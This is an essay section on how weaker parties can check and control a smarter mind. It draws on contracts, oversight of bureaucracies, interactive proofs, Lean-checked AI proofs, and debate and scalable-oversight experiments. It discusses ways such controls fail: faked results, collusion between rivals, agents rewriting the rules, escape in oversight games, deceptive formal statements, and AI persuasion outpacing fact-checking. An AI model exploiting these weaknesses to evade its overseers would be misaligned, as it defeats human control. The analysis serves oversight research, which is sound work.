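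In some fields, novices may have no prediction they can check for themselves, as they can with an eclipse. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it has no links to another field where they do have one.

Axe-throwing is clearly not an island, because anyone can see whether a thrower hits the target. Most of us couldn't tell a good result in particle physics from nonsense, but we can test the field indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. Nguyen thinks morality and art are the most likely to be islands. Good moral advice doesn't produce a result that anyone can check in this way, and a cruel person might not recognise it as good.

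The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts are useless, because the only people who need them cannot identify them. Nguyen replies that hardly anybody is a complete moral novice. You may have a friend who sees at once what takes you a month to work out. If you have usually ended up agreeing with her, you can reasonably take her advice when you have to decide quickly.

This suggests a further objection, which bears directly on minds greater than ours. If you judge people by how often they agree with you, you can never rate anyone above yourself, since you would count every disagreement as their mistake. Nguyen answers with the example of an academic adviser who keeps challenging your opinions, and each time you think it over, you find his argument was better than yours. This gives you reason to think he knows more than you, without any outside test.

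The grandmaster who called AlphaZero's bishop move clever after studying the analysis was in much the same position. But the method works only with someone whose arguments you can follow once you have heard them. Otherwise, you can't discover that they were better. A skilful persuader can also make a bad argument seem better, and a greater mind would presumably be a skilful persuader.

Nguyen thinks the main danger on an island is that people's mistakes grow. A racist picks advisers who seem wise to him, and they confirm and deepen his racism. This can happen even if he is diligent and open to criticism, because he uses his own judgement to choose the people who will correct it. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. He considers listening to everyone equally as a remedy, but in computer models this helped only on the assumption that more confident people were right more often.

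So a record in one field may tell us nothing about another. If a greater mind designed a hundred bridges and all of them stood, we would have excellent evidence that it understood bridges, but no evidence about whether its advice on treating animals was good. People with different moral views would disagree about whether to follow that advice. Nguyen admits that perfectly isolated fields may not exist. Even people who disagree about morality can see whether a policy has left a city hungry, and most of them would count that against whoever recommended it.

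### When there is no peer to ask

A patient who doubts one cardiologist can ask another. But if a mind knew more than every human expert, everyone would be a novice in comparison, and most of Goldman's sources of evidence would become less useful.

A mind smarter than ours could probably win an argument with any human whether or not it was right. Winning would be evidence of its ability, but it wouldn't be evidence that its claims were true unless we could check some of the statements it relied on. A structured debate between two such minds might tell us more.

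Agreement would help only if there were several minds of similar ability that had reached their opinions separately. If a thousand copies of one program agreed, we should count their opinion once, as we would with the guru's followers. Agreement among programs built by different people would be stronger evidence, though less so if the programs had learned from the same material. Human experts could confirm the parts they understood, but those are the parts where we would least need the greater mind's advice.

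Human examiners could certify a mind smarter than ours only up to the level at which they could mark its answers. Goldman suggests that once novices have verified an expert by her results, they can ask her about other experts whose records they don't know. Similarly, a mind we had good reason to trust could assess a slightly smarter one, which could then assess the next. But our confidence would fall quickly as the chain grew. If each assessment has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are sound is only 35 per cent.

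By Hardwig's reasoning, evidence of bias would matter more with a smarter being than with a human expert, because we would have none of the being's peers to catch a biased argument. That evidence would also be harder to get. We know what a drug company wants, but we might not know what the smarter being wanted, and so could not tell when it would gain by misleading us.

Track records are the best of these tests for judging a mind smarter than ours, because novices can check them without another expert. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse in Santa Fe, the people there can see for themselves whether the sky goes dark. A record can even show that a mind is better than every human expert, if events repeatedly prove it right where they were all wrong. We could also make its reward depend on results. But neither method helps much with advice whose effects will appear only after we are dead, or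 with a single irreversible decision unlike any before it.

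## Can contracts and institutions get good work from someone who knows more?

A track record may convince a patient that her doctor is competent, but a competent doctor can still recommend an operation because it pays well. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. Shareholders, employers and voters are all principals, and they often know far less than the people who work for them.

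The German sociologist Max Weber described the political version of this problem early in the twentieth century. He wrote that a political master facing trained officials is like a "dilettante" facing an expert, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or the people. Weber thought the Russian tsar, despite his absolute legal power, could seldom achieve anything lasting that displeased his bureaucrats, because he knew only what they told him. A constitutional king could control his officials better, because other people criticised them in public. So a ruler with less formal power sometimes had more control because of the institutions around him.

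### Paying for results

Suppose a landowner hires a geologist to find water. She knows no geology and can't tell a careful survey from a careless one. A careful survey gives a 0.8 chance of striking water, and a careless one gives 0.4. Being careful costs the geologist 2, counting his time and trouble in thousands of dollars. If she pays him a fixed fee, he gains nothing by taking care. If she adds a bonus b for water, he can expect

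0.8b − 2 if he is careful, and

0.4b if he is careless.

Care pays him at least as well as carelessness when 0.4b ≥ 2, that is, when b ≥ 5. A bonus slightly above 5 therefore gets her a careful survey, even though she never observes it and couldn't have judged it. The contract specifies a result and leaves the methods to him. However much more geology he knows than she does, she needs only to recognise water and to have a rough idea of what care costs him and how much it helps.

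If care raised the chance only from 0.4 to 0.5, the bonus would have to be at least 20, so this kind of contract becomes expensive when luck mostly decides the result. Even with a bonus of 5, she pays 4 on average for care that costs him 2. She could reduce his fixed fee to compensate, but then he would lose money whenever a careful survey found a dry hole. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that pay has to both reward work and divide risk, and that it is hard to do both well when the agent dislikes risk.

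The bonus also works only if the agent wants it. If the agent were an unfamiliar mind, the landowner could offer money or other resources, which are useful for so many goals that she might not need to know its final goal. But each success would make the agent more powerful, and she wouldn't know what it would do with that power.

### What the contract leaves out

Employers pay fixed wages far more often than this reasoning suggests they should, which Holmstrom and Milgrom found puzzling. Their explanation is that most jobs include some tasks that are hard to measure, and that paying for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest.

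Suppose the geologist has ten days to divide between finding water and making sure the well won't pollute a neighbour's spring. The landowner can see water but not the risk of pollution. She needs both kinds of work, so let's say their value to her is the number of days spent on one multiplied by the number spent on the other. On a fixed fee, the geologist doesn't mind how he divides his time and spends five days on each, which is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If a bonus for water makes each day of searching pay slightly better than a day of checking, he spends all ten days searching, and the value drops to 10 × 0 = 0.

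The fixed fee is better here only because the geologist will do some work without a bonus. Another remedy is to hire a second person to do the checking, so that nobody has to choose between paid and unpaid work.

A more capable agent could make this problem worse. A lazy geologist merely neglects the spring, but a brilliant one might find a way to get water by draining it. The landowner can add a clause about the spring if she thinks of it, but not about side effects she has never heard of.

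### Advice from someone with an interest

Often the principal wants information from an adviser and will make the decision herself. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much the adviser can convey when his interests differ from hers and he faces no direct penalty for misleading her.

Suppose a council asks an engineer what share of its budget to spend on repairing a bridge. The engineer knows the right share, but the council considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The council wants to spend the right share, while the engineer likes sturdy bridges and wants the council to spend b more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share spent and the share that side wants.

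Let b be 0.1. If the council believed exact figures, the engineer would add 0.1 to the truth. Once the council learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on, until exact figures were soon worthless. But he can still credibly say "low" when the right figure is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The council then spends the midpoint of the range he reports, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".

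He has no reason to lie. When the right figure is 0.3, the borderline between "low" and "high", he wants the council to spend 0.4. That is halfway between the 0.15 it would spend if he said "low" and the 0.65 it would spend if he said "high", so he doesn't care which word he uses. When the right figure is smaller he prefers 0.15, and when it is larger he prefers 0.65. His advice reduces the council's average squared error by about 63 per cent compared with no advice.

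The general formula for the borderline is 1/2 − 2b. It reaches 0 when b is 1/4, and from then on the engineer would want to say "high" whatever he knew. The council would ignore him and spend half its budget. When interests are closer, more categories are possible. The maximum number is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1,

which gives two categories when b is 0.1, three when it is 0.05 and seven when it is 0.01.

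The advice gets coarser only because the engineer's and the council's goals differ more. The gap in knowledge can't widen, since the engineer already knows everything relevant and the council knows nothing. This counts against the helplessness claim, because a far better informed adviser who wanted nearly what we want could tell us a great deal. But the council has to know the size of the difference in goals, b. If it thinks b is close to 0 when b is 0.3, it will believe whatever figure the engineer gives and overspend.

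The model also assumes that an adviser loses nothing by lying. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that an adviser can convey more if he loses something by lying. Kartik contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with another in which advisers can withhold facts but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose.

### Rival advisers

Under those conditions one interested party may be enough. Suppose an official test grades the batteries of used electric cars from 1 to 5, all equally common, and a seller can either show the certificate or keep quiet. If everyone kept quiet, buyers would assume the average grade, 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show their certificates. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, averaging 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. Sellers with a 2 would then do the same. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing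 to gain by showing the certificate, so buyers would know that a silent seller's battery was a 1.

This requires a buyer who knows that the test exists and that sellers want a high price. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary when the decision maker is informed in this way and can reason strategically. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough. A buyer who has never heard of battery tests won't notice that nobody mentions them, and a rival seller whose own battery is bad won't bring them up.

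Competition helps an ignorant listener more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a lawsuit, a fact that harms one side usually helps the other, so one of them has a reason to produce it. This is the most promising case for people dealing with smarter beings, because the people wouldn't know what facts to ask for. They would still have to be able to verify each fact.

Weber describes princes who tried something similar, setting up councils of experts and having them comment on one another's papers so that each kept the others in check. Frederick William I of Prussia hardly ever attended his ministers' meetings, but he had considerable influence through the decisions he wrote in the margins of their papers. The Russian ministries also fought each other with long memoranda, but Weber thought the tsar was still helpless, so rivalry between experts was not enough by itself.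 Milgrom and Roberts would have expected this if the tsar couldn't judge the memoranda and the ministries weren't opposed on the points he most needed to know about.

### Waiting for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for legislators to supervise officials. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work for abuses. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups ways to find out what the agency is doing and complain, and act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress may seem to neglect oversight when it is relying on fire alarms, which take less of its time and effort.

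Suppose an agency commits 100 isolated abuses among its thousands of decisions. An inspector who reads one file in a hundred will come across about one of them, and he still has to recognise it as an abuse. If half of the victims complain, Congress will hear of 50. A victim doesn't need to understand the agency's work to know that he has lost his pension, for example.

Some harms prompt no complaint, though. People who used radium paint could complain only after they fell ill, and only if they connected the illness with the paint. When several legislators share the job of responding to complaints, each may also leave it to the others. And an agent who knows who is likely to complain can treat those people well and exploit everybody else.

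Scholars disagree about whether all this amounts to control. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) reports that some assume officials will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, and conclude that delegating a decision is the same as abdicating, while others assume that oversight is sufficient. The first view is the helplessness claim applied to civil servants. Experiments can provide better evidence than assumptions, and economists have run some on ordinary people buying services from experts.

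### Four ways to run a repair shop

A car mechanic both decides what repair a customer needs and sells it to her. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer may know afterwards whether the car works but not whether she needed what she paid for. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) recreated this market in a laboratory with 936 students.

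In each of 16 rounds, a customer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 and a major one 6. The major treatment solved either problem, but the minor treatment solved only a minor one. A solution was worth 10 to the customer. The seller set a price for each treatment, and the customer chose whether to buy before anyone knew how serious the problem was. If she bought, only the seller learned which treatment she needed. If she didn't buy, each got 1.6.

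Some groups played under a liability rule, which obliged sellers to solve the problem. Under a verifiability rule, sellers could charge only for the treatment they had provided. In some groups, customers could also choose among four sellers after seeing their prices. Efficiency in the figures below is the share of the possible gain from trade that people achieved.

| Rule | Customers who bought | Efficiency | Customers who bought, with competition | Efficiency, with competition |
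|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 88% | 34% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | 98% | 88% |

Economic theory predicted that either rule would work by itself. Under verifiability, a seller who charges 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one earns 4 from both, so she has no reason to provide the wrong one. Customers should therefore insist on such prices. But sellers set prices with equal profits only about 4 per cent of the time. They most often charged 6 and 8, which earned them 4 from the minor treatment and only 2 from the major one. Without competition, 60 per cent of customers with a major problem got the minor treatment. Customers under verifiability earned 1.06 per round on average, less than they would have earned by not buying at all.

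Seeing which treatment they had received helped customers very little, since they didn't know which one they needed. A guarantee of the result helped them a great deal, but it didn't make sellers bill honestly. When customers had only the guarantee, sellers who provided the minor treatment for a minor problem charged for the major one 75 per cent of the time.

Where neither rule applied, letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised the share who bought from 45 to 63 per cent and reduced overcharging, but Dulleck and colleagues found no significant gain in efficiency.

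The experiment's rules made it impossible for a liable seller to leave a problem unsolved, so the study shows the value of a perfect guarantee. A real court would have to decide whether the repair had worked and, if not, whose fault it was. The results were also less bleak than theory predicted. With no rules, competition or reputations, 27 per cent of sellers provided the right treatment in every round, although cheating would have paid better.

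### Passengers in Athens

The airport passenger who couldn't predict his friend's route was right to expect that they would arrive, but he had the advantage of being driven by a friend. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues took taxis in Athens while pretending to know different amounts about the city and its fares.

In *Don't get taken for a ride* (2013), Balafoutas reports on 348 taxi rides that his team took on 16 routes in Greece. Three passengers at a time travelled separately between the same two places, a minute or two apart. One gave only the destination, in Greek. Another added, also in Greek, that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the fare rules either, since these are the same throughout the country. Most drivers were honest, but detours were about twice as long for the passengers who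 said they didn't know the city as for the apparent locals. Drivers overcharged about 20 per cent of the English speakers, compared with about 5 per cent of the others.

The 2011 working paper by Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues gives a better idea of the scale. It used satellite loggers to record the routes of 174 rides. Drivers took locals about 5 per cent further than the shortest route and strangers about 10 per cent further. The detours didn't save time. Every ride ended at the right place, so even a passenger who knew nothing about Athens could predict the outcome he cared about most.

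The drivers mostly cheated passengers about whatever those passengers seemed not to know, which fits the explanation that drivers were worried about getting caught. If they had cheated strangers simply because strangers were unlikely to return or complain to the authorities, we would expect English speakers to have gotten longer detours than Greek strangers, and they didn't. The drivers also didn't overcharge Greek strangers significantly more often than locals.

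Balafoutas concludes that customers should try not to look clueless. They might mention an imaginary doctor in the family, or ask a mechanic to put the old parts in the boot. A greater mind would probably see through the bluff about the doctor, but asking for the parts produces some evidence. So does following the taxi's route on a phone, which would work even if the driver knew that the passenger had never been to Athens.

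### Which conditions weaken as the gap grows?

The landowner's contract depended on her being able to recognise success. Water is just as easy to recognise when the geologist is cleverer, but he may be better at faking it. Suppose he can pour water down a dry hole just before she comes to look, at a cost of 1. With a bonus of 5 and no chance of getting caught, he makes 5 − 1 = 4 by cheating, compared with 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 by honest work. Raising the bonus widens this gap.

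She could fine him an amount F if she catches him, which happens with probability d. Honest work then pays at least as well if

d × (5 + F) ≥ 2.

The fine must be at least 15 if she catches one cheat in ten, and at least 195 if she catches one in a hundred. As the agent gets better at hiding his cheating, the penalty has to grow very fast, but it can't exceed what he has to lose. People might be able to impose a severe penalty on a machine if they controlled its electricity supply, but not if it had found another source of power.

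The landowner can protect herself by waiting to see whether the well still gives water in a year. This works for results that last and that nobody can fake for long. It works less well for the tasks we would most want to give a greater mind, such as advice on a question no human can answer, because we may not know what success looks like.

Rivals are useful only while they don't collude. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, they have nothing to gain by colluding, however clever they are. But few rivals are completely opposed, and two minds smarter than ours might strike a bargain at our expense without our noticing. The agents that joined forces against Hugging Face coordinated in ways their makers didn't intend, but they weren't rivals, so the case is little evidence of whether opposed machines would do the same.

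The most serious assumption is that the agent can't rewrite the rules. The landowner relies on a court that the geologist doesn't run, and a citizen's complaint is useless if the agency decides what happens to it. An agent who can change the contract, choose the judge or silence the people who complain escapes the bonus, the fine and the fire alarm. Skill at geology or chess doesn't give an agent that power, but a mind that exceeded us in practically every field would also exceed us in law, politics and persuasion. Its makers would have to limit what it could reach before they relied on a contract with it.

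## Can a weaker mind check what a stronger one says?

The landowner could pay for results because she could recognise water, even though she couldn't have found it herself. Many intellectual problems are similar, in that checking a solution takes far less ability than finding one. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture on the number 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Mathematicians knew that it had factors, but nobody had found them. According to a famous story, Cole worked out the number on one side of the blackboard without saying a word. On the other side he multiplied

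193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287,

got the same number and sat down to applause. He later said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays.

Cole's audience needed only school arithmetic to check his factors. The check would have worked even if he had been a known liar or far cleverer, because nobody can make two wrong factors multiply to the right number. Mathematicians haven't proved that finding solutions must be harder than checking them, which is the P versus NP question again. But if finding them turned out to be easy, our own computers could do it and we wouldn't need a stronger mind.

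A stronger mind can prove to a weaker one that a number has factors by showing it a pair of them, but it is less obvious how it could prove that something does not exist.

### A question with a secret answer

In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same, or isomorphic, if you can relabel the dots of one so that its lines match those of the other. Someone who claims that two graphs are the same can show you the relabelling, and you can check it line by line. But someone who claims that they differ has to convince you that no relabelling works, and there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible relabellings for a graph with 20 dots.

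In the mid-1980s, computer scientists found a way to check such a claim by asking questions. In this kind of procedure, called an interactive proof, a weaker verifier questions a powerful prover. Suppose the prover claims that graphs A and B differ.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. She relabels the dots of that graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.
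4. She compares its answer with the coin, then repeats the test with a new toss.

If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power will always be right, because the relabelled graph matches only one of them. If they are the same, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of answering correctly in all twenty rounds is then (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Even if the verifier at first gave the claim only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, twenty right answers would raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

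Greater intelligence doesn't help a lying prover, because the relabelled graph contains no information about the coin, just as a message encrypted with a one-time pad gives a spy no information about its contents. The verifier has to keep the coin secret and relabel the dots at random, since a prover that could read her notes would pass every time. Ordinary programs can now compare most graphs quickly, so nobody would need this test for 20 dots, but the same method works in other cases.

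A verifier can even check claims about differences she cannot perceive. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She can hold them behind her back, swap them or not, show them again and ask whether she swapped them. If he is right twenty times in a row, she has excellent evidence that the balls differ, though she still has no idea what red looks like. Nagel's nine-year-olds could test a claim this way without the concepts needed to understand it.

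### What Shamir proved

In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved exactly which questions a verifier can settle through such conversations, a result known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of questions whose answers a verifier can check interactively in a reasonable time, with a tiny chance of error. PSPACE is the set of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. (As with P versus NP, "reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) One such question is who would win a game of Go with perfect play, if the rules limited the number of moves. Working out the answer might take longer than the age of the universe, but the verifier could check it in a fairly short conversation with a prover that already knew it.

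Shamir built on a method that Carsten Lund and others had found for checking counts. Suppose a lamp has two switches, x and y, which are 0 when off and 1 when on, and it lights if at least one is on. The formula

f(x, y) = x + y − xy

gives 1 when the lamp lights and 0 when it doesn't. Three of the four settings light the lamp, but suppose the prover claims that all four do.

The verifier asks for the count as a function of x, with both settings of y already added together. The true function is f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 and would expose the lie. The prover therefore has to send a false function, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4. But two different straight lines cross at most once, so they disagree almost everywhere. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 57. The prover's function gives 115, and she can work out for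 herself that

f(57, 0) + f(57, 1) = 57 + 1 = 58.

The verifier could have done the count herself with two switches, but 100 switches have about 10^30 settings. The conversation still takes only 100 rounds, each of which replaces one switch with a random number. To protect its first lie, the prover has to tell another in every round, unless the verifier happens to pick a number where the false function gives the right value. At the end, she only has to put 100 numbers into the formula. In practice, both parties use remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers manageable.

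This is the strongest formal argument against total helplessness, because the theorem holds however intelligent the prover is, even if it is dishonest. The verifier doesn't need to know anything about the prover's goals or methods. Strictly speaking, she learns about the lamp rather than the prover, but she also learns whether the prover's answer was true, which is what people would most want to know about a greater mind's advice.

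The theorem applies only to questions stated exactly, and someone who wants to know whether a drug is safe has no formula to start from. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a prover will be willing to take part, or that it will be able to find the answer, because some questions in PSPACE are probably too hard for any possible mind.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians now have to check many claims by a machine that can apparently do things they couldn't. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. They include claimed solutions to famous problems, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer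 science. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed these solutions. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

About 42 per cent of the main results also have a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author, human or machine, writes out every definition and step, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The word "sorry" marks a step the author has left unproved. OpenAI published solutions to ten other problems in August 2026, with a 249-page manuscript, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry".

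People can rely on a Lean proof without following the argument themselves. To trust a manuscript without one, they have to follow the argument or trust somebody who has, and following it can take specialists months or years. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that, for some earlier research-level problems, correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean applies the same rules whether the author is a student or a superintelligence, and it would reject a step with the wrong sign because the step wouldn't follow.

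But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean defines subtraction for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that the result never goes below 0, which makes 2 − 3 equal to 0. Someone who forgot this might try to show that a and b are equal by asking for a proof that a − b is 0. He could get a valid proof even if a is smaller than b. A theorem can also be true but empty. For example, it's true that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, but only because there are no such numbers.

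A deceptive author could hide a trick like this in a long series of definitions. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* says that experts still have to check the translation from the informal proof into code. As a precaution, people can write the formal statement themselves before the machine starts work. This helps most when the statement is short and uses definitions that mathematicians have already tested. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about the August results, OpenAI says that it helped to formalise the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness. Readers who haven't studied the definitions are still trusting OpenAI to some extent.

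They also have to trust the checker and the axioms. Programmers have found bugs in proof checkers, and a greater mind might find one that nobody else had noticed. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker would reduce this risk. Lean can also list every axiom that a proof uses, so an author can't easily slip in an extra one.

A valid proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) distinguishes checking a proof from understanding the ideas that make it work. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the proofs and stressed that people still need to understand the results. Still, a mathematician can use a theorem without understanding its proof.

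### Two liars and a judge

Most questions we would want to ask a greater mind have answers that can't be formally proved. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests having two AI systems argue about such questions in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses. People already use competing experts and opposing lawyers in a similar way, but developers could train AI systems specifically to expose each other's false claims.

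The proposal depends on the assumption that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues give the example of a traveller choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have known about the passport problem or the express service, but she can judge each point once somebody raises it.

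The judge may have to do very little to catch a lie. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000. If she correctly says 41,538, her error is in the upper half, and if she says 41,539, it is in the lower half. Bob names the half that contains the error, Alice has to divide that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge can catch the lie by checking whether that number is prime, without counting all the primes herself.

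Irving and colleagues showed that perfect debaters could settle any question in PSPACE before a judge with limited computing time. Shamir's verifier can settle the same questions, but it catches lies with algebra and random numbers, whereas a debate judge relies on an opponent to point them out. This makes debate easier to use in ordinary language, but it works only if the opponent can find the lie.

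The original proof assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. They didn't remove a difficulty that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, when they found arguments so long and tangled that an honest debater could know the conclusion was false without being able to say which step was wrong. Lying would then be easier than refuting the lie. If the argument had 1,000 steps and Bob could only point to one at random, he would miss the error 999 times out of 1,000.

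### How often do judges get it right?

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only four or six pixels of each picture. Two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to support different answers. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate in words. Judges answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Each question had two possible answers, and language models that could read the story argued for each one. A program marked which of their quotations came from the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser instructed to defend the wrong answer half the time.

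| Experiment | Task | Judge | Without debaters or adviser | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Recognise a digit from four pixels | Program | 48.2% | not tested | 85.2% |
| Irving and colleagues | Recognise a digit from six pixels | Program | 59.4% | not tested | 88.9% |
| Khan and colleagues | Answer questions about an unread story | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
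| Khan and colleagues | Answer questions about an unread story | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. A persuasive liar apparently does less harm when somebody equally persuasive can answer him. But the result depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues admit that without them, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story and the judge could not have checked it. The judges were also as capable as the debaters, except that they could not read the text.

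In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters. They did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate usually also helped more than letting the judge answer alone. When both sides had the same information and the debaters were only more capable, debate gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone. This last result is less encouraging, because a greater mind would be more capable as well as better informed.

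In another test, Kenton and colleagues let advisers argue for whichever answer they preferred. The advisers chose correctly on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task. With a single adviser, the judge was about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. In debate, the judge noticed much more often when the side that had chosen its answer was wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser, so people mostly use these systems in the arrangement that makes wrong answers harder to notice.

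The models in these experiments are now old. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games, with one side overseeing the other. In the debate game, the judge had to pick the true answer to questions that invite common misconceptions. In the others, the overseer had to identify a hidden killer, find a fault planted in a program, or stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play.

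The researchers gave each model Elo ratings for the games and compared them with its general ability, measured by a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger. They allowed for a chain of overseers, each checking one somewhat stronger than itself.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
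|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding the fault in the program | 10.0% |
| Preventing the escape | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. All four figures are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results of simplified games. More hopefully, Engels and colleagues also found that more capable models were better judges of debates but hardly any better at misleading a judge. With faulty programs, ability helped the models that planted faults more than those that looked for them. So the same gap in ability may be much more dangerous in one task than in another.

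Things that have nothing to do with the truth can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate between language models about a detective story and chose between two suspects. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to fix an early impression in the reader's mind. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. Of the rewritten debates, the researchers used only those that had already influenced at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The effects might also partly cancel out if both sides used the same tricks.

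### Convinced without checking

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026) studied persuasion without an opponent to answer the persuader. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

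The advantage seems to have come from quantity. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to about one every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them.

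Listeners seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other party had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones, so the feeling of having learned something is poor evidence that what one has heard is true.

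People also acted on what the AI systems told them. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

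Most of the policy questions had no agreed right answer, and nobody had asked the listeners to verify anything, so this was not a test of careful judges. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had an opposing debater to challenge false claims, a program to verify quotations and no more than 900 words to read. Those conditions probably explain why persuasive debaters helped them find the truth.

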